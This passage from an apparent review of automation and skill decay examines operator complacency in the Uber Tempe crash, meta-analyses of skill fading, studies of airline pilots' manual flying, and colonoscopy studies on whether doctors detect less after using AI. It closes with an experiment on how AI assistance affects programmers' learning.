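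She had moved her attention to something else, so her behaviour does not look like the vigilance decrement, in which a person keeps watching but notices less. In the crash, she had to discover the problem herself. About 19 minutes earlier, the software had alerted her that it was about to disengage, and she took the wheel within three seconds. One incident proves little, but this one suggests that she could respond quickly when alerted.

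She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Even if it had made no dangerous error on those trips, the record would be consistent with an error rate as high as about 4% per trip, because at that rate 73 safe trips in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. No operator could conclude from this experience that the software was safe enough to leave unwatched. She also could not safely check it only now and then, as an operator can with a slow distillation column, because the whole emergency took less than six seconds.

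The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator, and it had given her a performance award a few months before the crash.

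Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking of the operator as the cause and Uber as only a contributor. He argues that so many uneventful laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable. He also dislikes the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the operator's mind. He has a point about the ranking, since the NTSB itself called the distraction typical, and a company can plan for typical behaviour. But "inevitable" is too strong. Some decline in attention was to be expected of anyone in that seat, but watching a television show was not, and the case includes no information about how Uber's other operators behaved on the same route.

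After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and left Volvo's warning and braking systems on while its own software was driving.

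## How skills fade when a machine takes over the practice

The operator in the Tempe test car presumably knew how to drive, but missed the pedestrian because she was looking down. Operators who watch closely can also miss an automation error if they have left the work to a machine for so long that they no longer know what correct work looks like. Rebuilding that skill takes practice, whereas an alert can make an inattentive operator look up within seconds.

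### Lost skills, missing skills and missing information

Suppose three operators at a distillation column cannot tell whether the AI's latest valve setting is wrong. The first used to adjust the valves by hand but has lost the skill through disuse. The second joined after the AI took over and never acquired it. The third is skilled but has just returned from two weeks' leave and doesn't know how the column has been behaving. Gan and Gan similarly distinguish a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated from an expert who has not followed the current situation.

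A supervisor could brief all three on the column's recent behaviour and ask them to choose settings on a simulator. The operator back from leave should do well, so a better handover would have been enough. The other two would still struggle, perhaps equally. The former manual operator will probably improve faster, because people usually relearn a skill more quickly than they first learned it, while the recruit needs a full course.

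### What practice maintains

Operators who control a process by hand learn which readings normally go together, so an unusually small outflow with a steady level looks odd. They learn to estimate what a value should be before an instrument or a computer supplies it. When a reading differs from their estimate, they practice working out why.

Pilots use estimates to check the flight management computer, which calculates a route and steers the aircraft along it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, note that when the computer works out where to begin the descent, the crew should back it up with an informal calculation. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, so a descent from 35,000 feet to 5,000 takes about 90 miles. If somebody has typed in the wrong altitude and the computer plans to start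 down 60 miles out, a pilot who does the sum will see that something is wrong, but one who has stopped doing it may miss the error because 60 miles looks plausible.

The arithmetic is easy, but wind and speed change the true distance, so the pilot also has to judge how large a difference to accept. Pilots learn to do this by making many such estimates and seeing how they turn out.

### How quickly unused skills fade

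In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who learned something and then stopped practising it. They expressed each loss as an effect size, d, which is the average score after the gap minus the average score at the end of training, in standard deviations. (This is not the d′ of signal detection theory.) For 178 of the results, they grouped the losses by the length of the gap:

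| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | About 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.27 means the average person after more than a year scores below about 90% of people who have just finished training.

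The table shows a smaller loss of skill after one to three months than after one week, probably because each row combines different studies of different tasks. It is good evidence that unused skills fade a lot, but a poor guide to how much an operator will have lost by a particular date.

A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports about skills that involve movement and treated time as a continuous variable. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month, or about one per year. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months.

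The type of task also matters. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 for physical ones. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32. Checking a machine is mostly cognitive work in which accuracy matters, so it is probably one of the skills that fade more. People also lost far more when the test conditions differed from the training conditions (2.07, against 0.94 when they were similar), although only four results involved different conditions. An operator who trained in a quiet simulator may face a similar mismatch when diagnosing a fault among a dozen alarms.

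Researchers disagree about whether people forget fixed sequences of steps, such as the checks before a flight, faster than continuous tasks. Arthur and colleagues had expected fixed sequences to fade faster but found the opposite. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found that fixed sequences did fade faster. Both meta-analyses found that skills fade more when the task is more cognitive.

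About 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues analysed came from laboratories, and the participants had stopped practising altogether. But operators of automated systems still see the task every day. If following a machine's work counts as practice, they should lose less skill than those participants did.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

An older study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found that pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their ability to scan instruments and move the controls, but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of where they were. Casner and colleagues tested whether the same happens to pilots who keep flying but leave most of the work to automation. They had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, fly a simulator with various automated systems on or off. A second pilot carried out tasks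 on request but gave no advice.

The pilots' control of the aircraft held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both aids turned off, the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer). Even so, the group kept to most of its assigned courses, speeds and altitudes without them. The main exception was the busy few minutes when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two manual conditions, they strayed from 38% of the assigned speeds.

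The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to find their way with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, and none of them ever practised this. All but one could still tune the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next. Seven were off by two miles or more in judging where they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error.

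Casner and colleagues then introduced instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| One heading indicator was skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
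| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Pilots noticed that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but they responded less reliably. Twelve of the 16 pilots followed a faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although there was a working one on the other side of the cockpit. All five who did not look at another altimeter made this mistake.

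Pilots notice errors by scanning the instruments, more than by moving the controls smoothly, and their scanning seems to have survived. They were weaker at keeping track of the flight, which lets them know what to expect, and at cross-checking, which gives them independent evidence to compare with that expectation. A pilot with these weaknesses might notice a needle behaving strangely but miss a wrong route that looks normal, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did.

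The experiment also suggests why the cognitive skills were weak. The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. When the computer was navigating, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow along mentally keep their skills, and that those who leave the navigation to the computer lose them. The correlation fits this explanation, but pilots whose minds wander may navigate badly for other reasons. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly with radio beacons, so they probably once had the skill and lost it, but nobody had tested them earlier in their careers.

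### Recent practice and total experience

Researchers have also used larger studies to find out which kind of experience protects manual flying skills. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline in a simulator, just after their annual licence check. With one engine out and no automation, they had to fly an approach and then abandon the landing. Their performance depended more on how many approaches they had flown by hand in the previous month than on how much manual flying they had done over their careers. Recent practice particularly affected how well they held their speed.

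Ebbatson also recorded the pilots' control movements, because trainees in an earlier experiment made smaller inputs as they gained skill, although their flight paths changed little. A pilot can therefore lose some skill and still follow the right path by working harder. An airline that monitors only the path may not notice the decline until the pilot has to deal with something else at the same time.

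In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours on average but had made only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The first officers had about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Both groups had to fly by hand along the radio beams that lead down to a runway. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed beyond the limits that apply in a licence test.

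The captains were also 20 years older and flew a much larger aircraft, so recent practice was not the only difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, partly addressed this by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the best predictor of performance, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. This evidence is observational, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, but it agrees with Ebbatson's result and gives reason to doubt that a long career preserves the skills of an operator who has stopped practising them.

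These studies find more decline in manual control than Casner and colleagues did, perhaps because they measured it more finely and tested more pilots. They did not test whether pilots could notice an error.

Pilots may not realise how much skill they have lost. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline licence. Haslbeck and colleagues report that pilots in Gillen's research had rated their own skills higher than their flying justified.

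### The accountants who had to work by hand again

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees discovered by accident that its staff had lost skills. For more than a decade, software had handled the accounts for the firm's fixed assets, which are long-lasting property such as machines and buildings. Accountants have to write off part of the cost of these assets each year. In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general accounting system that did not automate this work, so its accountants had to calculate the write-offs themselves, usually in a spreadsheet.

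The workers had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complex procedures. Lenharo (2026) writes in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They also thought they were likely to make mistakes. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this latent deskilling, because nobody could see the loss while the software was running.

The evidence is 18 interviews with 16 people, including staff at the company that supplied the software. Nobody tested the accountants before or after the change, and the new system gave them more work and harder work, which may explain some of their difficulties without any loss of skill. Other research on business software is mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one study that found no deskilling among users of a company-wide planning system, and another in which people came to know less about the task but more about the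 software.

Accounting is not safety-critical, but the Finnish accountants can be legally responsible for the tax reports they file. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that losing obsolete skills is necessary, and that the problem arises when workers remain accountable for tasks they don't understand well enough. The accountants could relearn what they had once known, but Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that he also worries about people who enter a profession after the machine has taken over its basic tasks.

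### Can people spot errors in work they can no longer do?

The study did not test whether the accountants would also have missed the software's mistakes. They might have caught them, because people often recognise errors in things they cannot do themselves. For example, a listener who cannot play the piano can still hear a wrong note.

People can detect some errors without being able to do the task, but errors that look plausible are harder to catch. Suppose a firm buys a machine for €12,000 and writes it off in equal parts over five years, or €2,400 per year. If the software writes off €24,000 in the first year, anyone can see that this is more than the machine cost. If it writes off €2,000, only someone who works out the right figure will notice the error. Similarly, to notice a valve setting that is wrong but well inside the normal range, an operator has to work out at least a rough answer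 of their own, which is a large part of doing the task.

The pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment nearly always noticed a faulty instrument, even though many of them navigated badly, so weak performance did not stop them from noticing errors. But the faults appeared on instruments that pilots look at constantly, and people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. The researchers also did not ask the pilots to check a subtly wrong route, a task that would have required the skills that had faded.

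Memory research gives some support to the view that the ability to detect errors also fades. Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell by 0.85 standard deviations on recognition tests and 0.96 on recall tests. The gap should be much larger if people could still recognise a correct answer after forgetting how to produce one. However, recognising something learned in a course is only roughly similar to spotting a machine's error.

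Operators who can do a task themselves may also miss the machine's errors. In the life-support experiment, many participants accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis of a fault that they could presumably have diagnosed on their own.

Some researchers therefore treat monitoring as a skill that operators can learn separately. Gan and Gan argue that an organization need not preserve every task that taught its staff to check, because simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises may replace routine work. They cite medical education research in which deliberate practice on simulators taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They also caution that such exercises may not include the range of cases found in ordinary work. The life-support studies offer some support, since participants who had seen the aid make errors during training checked it more thoroughly.

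Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suggest that airlines may practise the same few familiar failures. They recommend studying whether active monitoring preserves skill, but question whether people can get better at monitoring a machine that seldom fails.

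People who stop doing a task probably keep much of their ability to notice that something looks odd. They are more likely to lose the ability to notice errors that look plausible and to work out what has gone wrong. Direct evidence is scarce because most studies of fading skill test only whether people can still perform the task. Studies of AI assistance in colonoscopy come closer to testing detection, because the task itself is to find abnormal growths.

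### Air France Flight 447

Haslbeck and colleagues cite Air France Flight 447 and Asiana Flight 214 as prominent disasters that indicate a lack of manual flying skill. Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic Ocean on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, published its final report in 2012.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, with the captain resting and two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight-control computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. He held the nose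 up for most of the descent, and the aircraft hit the water a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

This was mainly an automation failure rather than an automation error. The autopilot signalled that it had disconnected, so the copilots knew at once that they had to fly the aircraft by hand. They also had to work out what was wrong.

The BEA found that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that altitude. Their abrupt early inputs therefore look more like the result of a skill they had never practised than of one that had faded, although a general lack of manual flying may have made the inputs worse.

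The crew also failed to diagnose the problem, because they never recognised the stall. Casner and colleagues' pilots had similar trouble when all their airspeed readings were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times. But 14 lowered the nose at the first warning, whereas the Air France copilot mostly kept it raised. This suggests that ordinary rustiness can explain a crew's confusion about speed better than it explains the copilot's response. The comparison is loose, because the 747 warns of a stall by shaking the control column, which may be harder to ignore than the A330's spoken warning.

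Missing and misleading information also contributed to the accident. The crew had no display of the angle at which air met the wings, which would have shown the stall directly. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data and the stall warning stopped. It could restart when the copilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to bring the problem back. The flight director also reappeared at times with commands that may have encouraged him to keep the nose up, an automation error that the crew did not catch. According to the BEA, surprise and poor coordination between the copilots also weakened their response.

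Lost manual practice is therefore at most a partial explanation. Flying more approaches by hand would have made the copilots better at approaches, but they would still have had little practice at handling an airliner in thin air without reliable speed readings, which they faced that night.

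## What studies of AI assistance show about unaided skill

Colonoscopy allows a fairly direct test of unaided detection, the share of hazards a person finds without the automated aid. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back out, often looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyse the same video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining. When the AI is off, the doctor searches alone, so researchers can compare how often doctors find growths unaided before and after they have worked with the AI.

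### Four clinics in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days when they worked without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). Both counts include a few cancers. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies after AI arrived at each centre, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

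After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the researchers calculated that the odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.69 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change, and the whole interval is below 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, in which the equipment automatically switched the AI on or off for colonoscopies depending on the date. The study of unaided skill covered patients who came for diagnosis rather than screening, and they got whichever setting applied that day. Doctors therefore could not save the AI for patients they expected to be difficult. This helps make patients with and without AI comparable, but only in the period after AI arrived. Nobody randomly assigned patients to come before or after its arrival, so anything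 else that changed that winter could have affected the result.

The flow of patients changed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from afterwards, 734 of them with AI. The later patients examined without AI were slightly younger and more often men than those examined before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex but not for unrecorded differences, and the records did not give the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of the patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers such differences a major concern. She also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect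 how many adenomas they found.

In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised adenoma detection by about a fifth. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, a similar gain would have raised detection from 28.4%, the rate without AI a few months earlier, to about 34%. With AI, the doctors found an adenoma in only 25.3% of patients, although the drop from 28.4% could be due to chance. Whatever lowered detection in the colonoscopies without AI may therefore have affected those with AI too. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have searched less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

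Unaided detection fell at all four centres, with the largest falls at the two that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression to the mean should also have raised the lowest results, and those fell too. The drop was also larger among the five women, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. These subgroups are too small to explain the difference, but they show how much the overall result depends on a few people.

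### The published letters and the reply

In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors' skills may have shifted rather than simply declined. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole lining or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

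The Polish results slightly support this idea. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy), so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were rare, so the study could easily have missed a real change. The study also lacks inspection times and a record of how much of the lining the doctors exposed, so nobody can tell whether they had shifted their attention to something useful.

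Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who use AI look for its markings rather than for polyps. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which AI reduced how far people's eyes travelled over the image and led them to mistake normal tissue for polyps more often. If the reduced eye movement persisted when the AI was off, it would explain a decline in unaided detection, but the experiment only compared viewing with and without AI and did not test for a lasting effect. Levartovsky and Kopylov also raise the problem of sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas and that the Polish study did not include in its detection rate.

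In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, and called for rigorous trials. They also repeated the argument that if using AI makes doctors worse without it, earlier trials whose comparison groups consisted of such doctors will have exaggerated AI's benefit. At the Polish centres, AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% in the later period, but the original rate was 28.4%. Zhou finds the claim about earlier trials hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI.

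The doctors were still using AI on other days, although the reply describes the decline as happening once AI was withdrawn. Their continued use of AI is an important difference from the next study.

### Three clinics in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again after the clinic had removed it. Six of the doctors were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Although Pedersen and colleagues call the study a trial, it had no randomised comparison group, and the researchers instead compared the doctors' later results with their earlier ones.

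The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp that the doctor estimated to be 5 mm or larger by comparing it with an instrument. The Norwegian colonoscopy registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
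| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group's unaided detection changed significantly afterwards. Three of the six experienced doctors ended with a lower rate than they started with, and three with a higher one.

The less experienced group's rate seems to have risen from 31.9% to 36.3%, but its odds ratio is close to 1. Three of the group's seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with low rates. Doctors who had found more polyps from the beginning therefore did most of the colonoscopies in that phase, and the odds ratio takes this into account.

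These doctors were also still learning. Their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. The experienced doctors are a better test of deskilling because they had less left to learn. However, AI did not improve their detection while they used it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If they largely ignored the AI, they had no reason to search less carefully, which may explain why they kept their skill.

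### Do the two studies conflict?

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent. One study reported a significant decline and the other did not, but that alone does not mean that they disagree. The fairest comparison is between the Polish doctors and the experienced Norwegian ones:

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
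|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| AI during the later period | In use on other days | Withdrawn |
| Detection, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio without adjusting for patients' characteristics (95% CI) | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

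A rough test is to divide the difference between the two effects by its standard error. Odds ratios are easier to compare as logarithms, because their confidence intervals are then roughly symmetrical. The standard error of each logarithm is the width of its confidence interval divided by 3.92, which gives about 0.126 for Poland and 0.099 for Norway. The test is then:

z = (ln 0.93 − ln 0.70) / √(0.126² + 0.099²) ≈ 0.284 / 0.160 ≈ 1.8

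A difference is conventionally considered significant if z is above 1.96. If the true effects were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7 or 8% of the time. Using the adjusted Polish odds ratio of 0.69 also gives a z of about 1.8. The test is only approximate because the studies counted different things, but it shows that their results do not clearly conflict.

The Norwegian result also does not rule out a substantial loss. For a doctor who starts with a detection rate of 28.3%, the confidence interval ranges from a drop to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland, to a rise to about 31%.

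If the effects do differ, the continued use of AI in Poland is a plausible reason. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear after the AI is removed. Their results would look much the same if a temporary loss had occurred. If an experienced doctor's detection rate was six percentage points lower for the first 30 colonoscopies after the AI was removed and then recovered, the average for that phase would fall by only about one point, because the experienced doctors performed about 174 colonoscopies each. The study found a drop of roughly that size, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

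The studies' different outcome measures could also help explain their different results. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm. If doctors who have worked with AI mainly miss very small polyps, the loss could appear in the Polish results but not in the Norwegian ones. The steady number of advanced adenomas in the Polish study is compatible with this explanation, but neither study tested it.

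Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas even improved faster on colonoscopies without AI. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

### Lost skill, less effort or a different criterion

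Neither study measured how often doctors missed an adenoma, because nobody knew how many adenomas the patients had. If 40% of patients have an adenoma and doctors find one in 71% of those patients, the detection rate is 28.4%. The rate would fall to 22.4% if doctors found adenomas in only 56% of the patients who had them, or if they still found them in 71% but only 31.5% of patients had one.

Even a real decline in performance could have several causes. Doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, which would lower their sensitivity (d′). They may have inspected the lining more quickly or less thoroughly, or raised their response criterion, leaving alone doubtful spots they would once have removed. Neither study reports false alarms, such as healthy tissue mistaken for a growth, so their results cannot distinguish lost skill from a changed criterion.

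The timing of the decline in Poland makes a gradual loss of skill through disuse less likely. The doctors had decades of experience, the decline appeared within about three months, and they still performed nearly half of the later colonoscopies in the study without AI. People can change how carefully they search much faster than they forget how to recognise something. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost ability.

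Some experiments in breast screening also show that detection can fall without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite one in which readers found less when they expected support from a computer. Sánchez describes another in which ten readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their higher rate without AI shows that they still had the skill. In Poland the AI was off too, so a similar explanation would apply only if the doctors' way of searching carried over from one day to the next.

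A better test would use recorded colonoscopies in which experts had already identified every visible polyp. Doctors would watch clips with and without polyps before they started using AI and again several months later, while a randomly chosen comparison group continued to work without AI. This would provide a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and changes in the patients could not affect either. Watching a clip does not test how well a doctor moves the camera or exposes the lining, so researchers would also need inspection times from real colonoscopies to find out whether the doctors were searching less thoroughly at work.

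### Learning a skill with AI

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they used AI. People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill, which was Bainbridge's worry about operators who had never run a plant by hand. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software engineers, more than half of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The engineers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

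The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme included the research. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the effect is large either way (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

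The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this practice taught them. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not originally plan to compare types of question. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so it does not show how much either group would remember a month later. It also does not show whether they would notice an error in code that an AI had just written for them.

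Testing people without AI also requires making sure they do not use it. In two of the pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers then recruited people through a different service and checked recordings of their screens.

The recordings also showed that people used the assistant in very different ways:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
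|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

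The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers who had no AI. The people who asked only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who had the AI write everything. Those who had the AI find the errors scored lowest, even though they took the longest.

These differences do not prove that asking for explanations protects learning. The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. To test whether explanations help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that explains or one that only writes code. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that write code on their own, because users don't even have to think of a question.

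Other experiments have produced mixed results on average but a similar pattern of use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several of them:

- Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone without it. Those who had used the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had asked it to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was gone.
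- In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, people did better while they had help but about 0.42 standard deviations worse when they later worked alone. The harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.
- Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved the essays of people in a study of 117 participants, but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

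AI assistance can therefore improve unaided performance as well as weaken it. But in these experiments too, people chose how to use the AI, so differences between them could partly explain the pattern.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also found better results among new colonoscopists who had learned with AI. It compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the researchers examined the first 1,000 that each then performed without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. They also found more serrated lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which Levartovsky and Kopylov feared AI users would miss.

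One possible reason is that the trainees learned from the AI's frequent alerts to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors took about a minute longer per colonoscopy, although the time was missing for 38% of the procedures. But with only three doctors in each group and no random assignment, a couple of talented trainees could account for the whole difference. The 6,000 patients make the detection rates precise for these six doctors, but do not make up for having so few doctors. The result is a reason to doubt that training with AI must produce weaker doctors, but it is not good evidence that it produces better ones.

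### Measured loss and worry about loss

Sánchez searched for clinical studies in July and August 2026 and found only one, the Polish study, with direct evidence about unaided skill after AI use. He did not include the Norwegian trial, so his count is incomplete. The breast-screening experiments he describes compare readers with and without AI but do not follow them over months of routine use. The tests of airline pilots described earlier involved older automation, not AI.

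Surveys of professionals are easier to carry out than studies of performance, but they measure opinions. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 specialists in 10 countries who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as cameras passed into the airways. Of the respondents, 73% were concerned that routine use of AI would erode doctors' skills, and 83% that it would keep trainees from developing them. AI is still uncommon in this specialty, so most respondents were presumably predicting a loss of skill rather than reporting one they had seen. Marchi and Corbetta state that they did not measure skill. They also call the Polish study a prospective demonstration of deskilling, but Budzyń and colleagues looked back at existing records and concluded only that AI "might" reduce unaided detection.

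## Whether to assist operators or replace them

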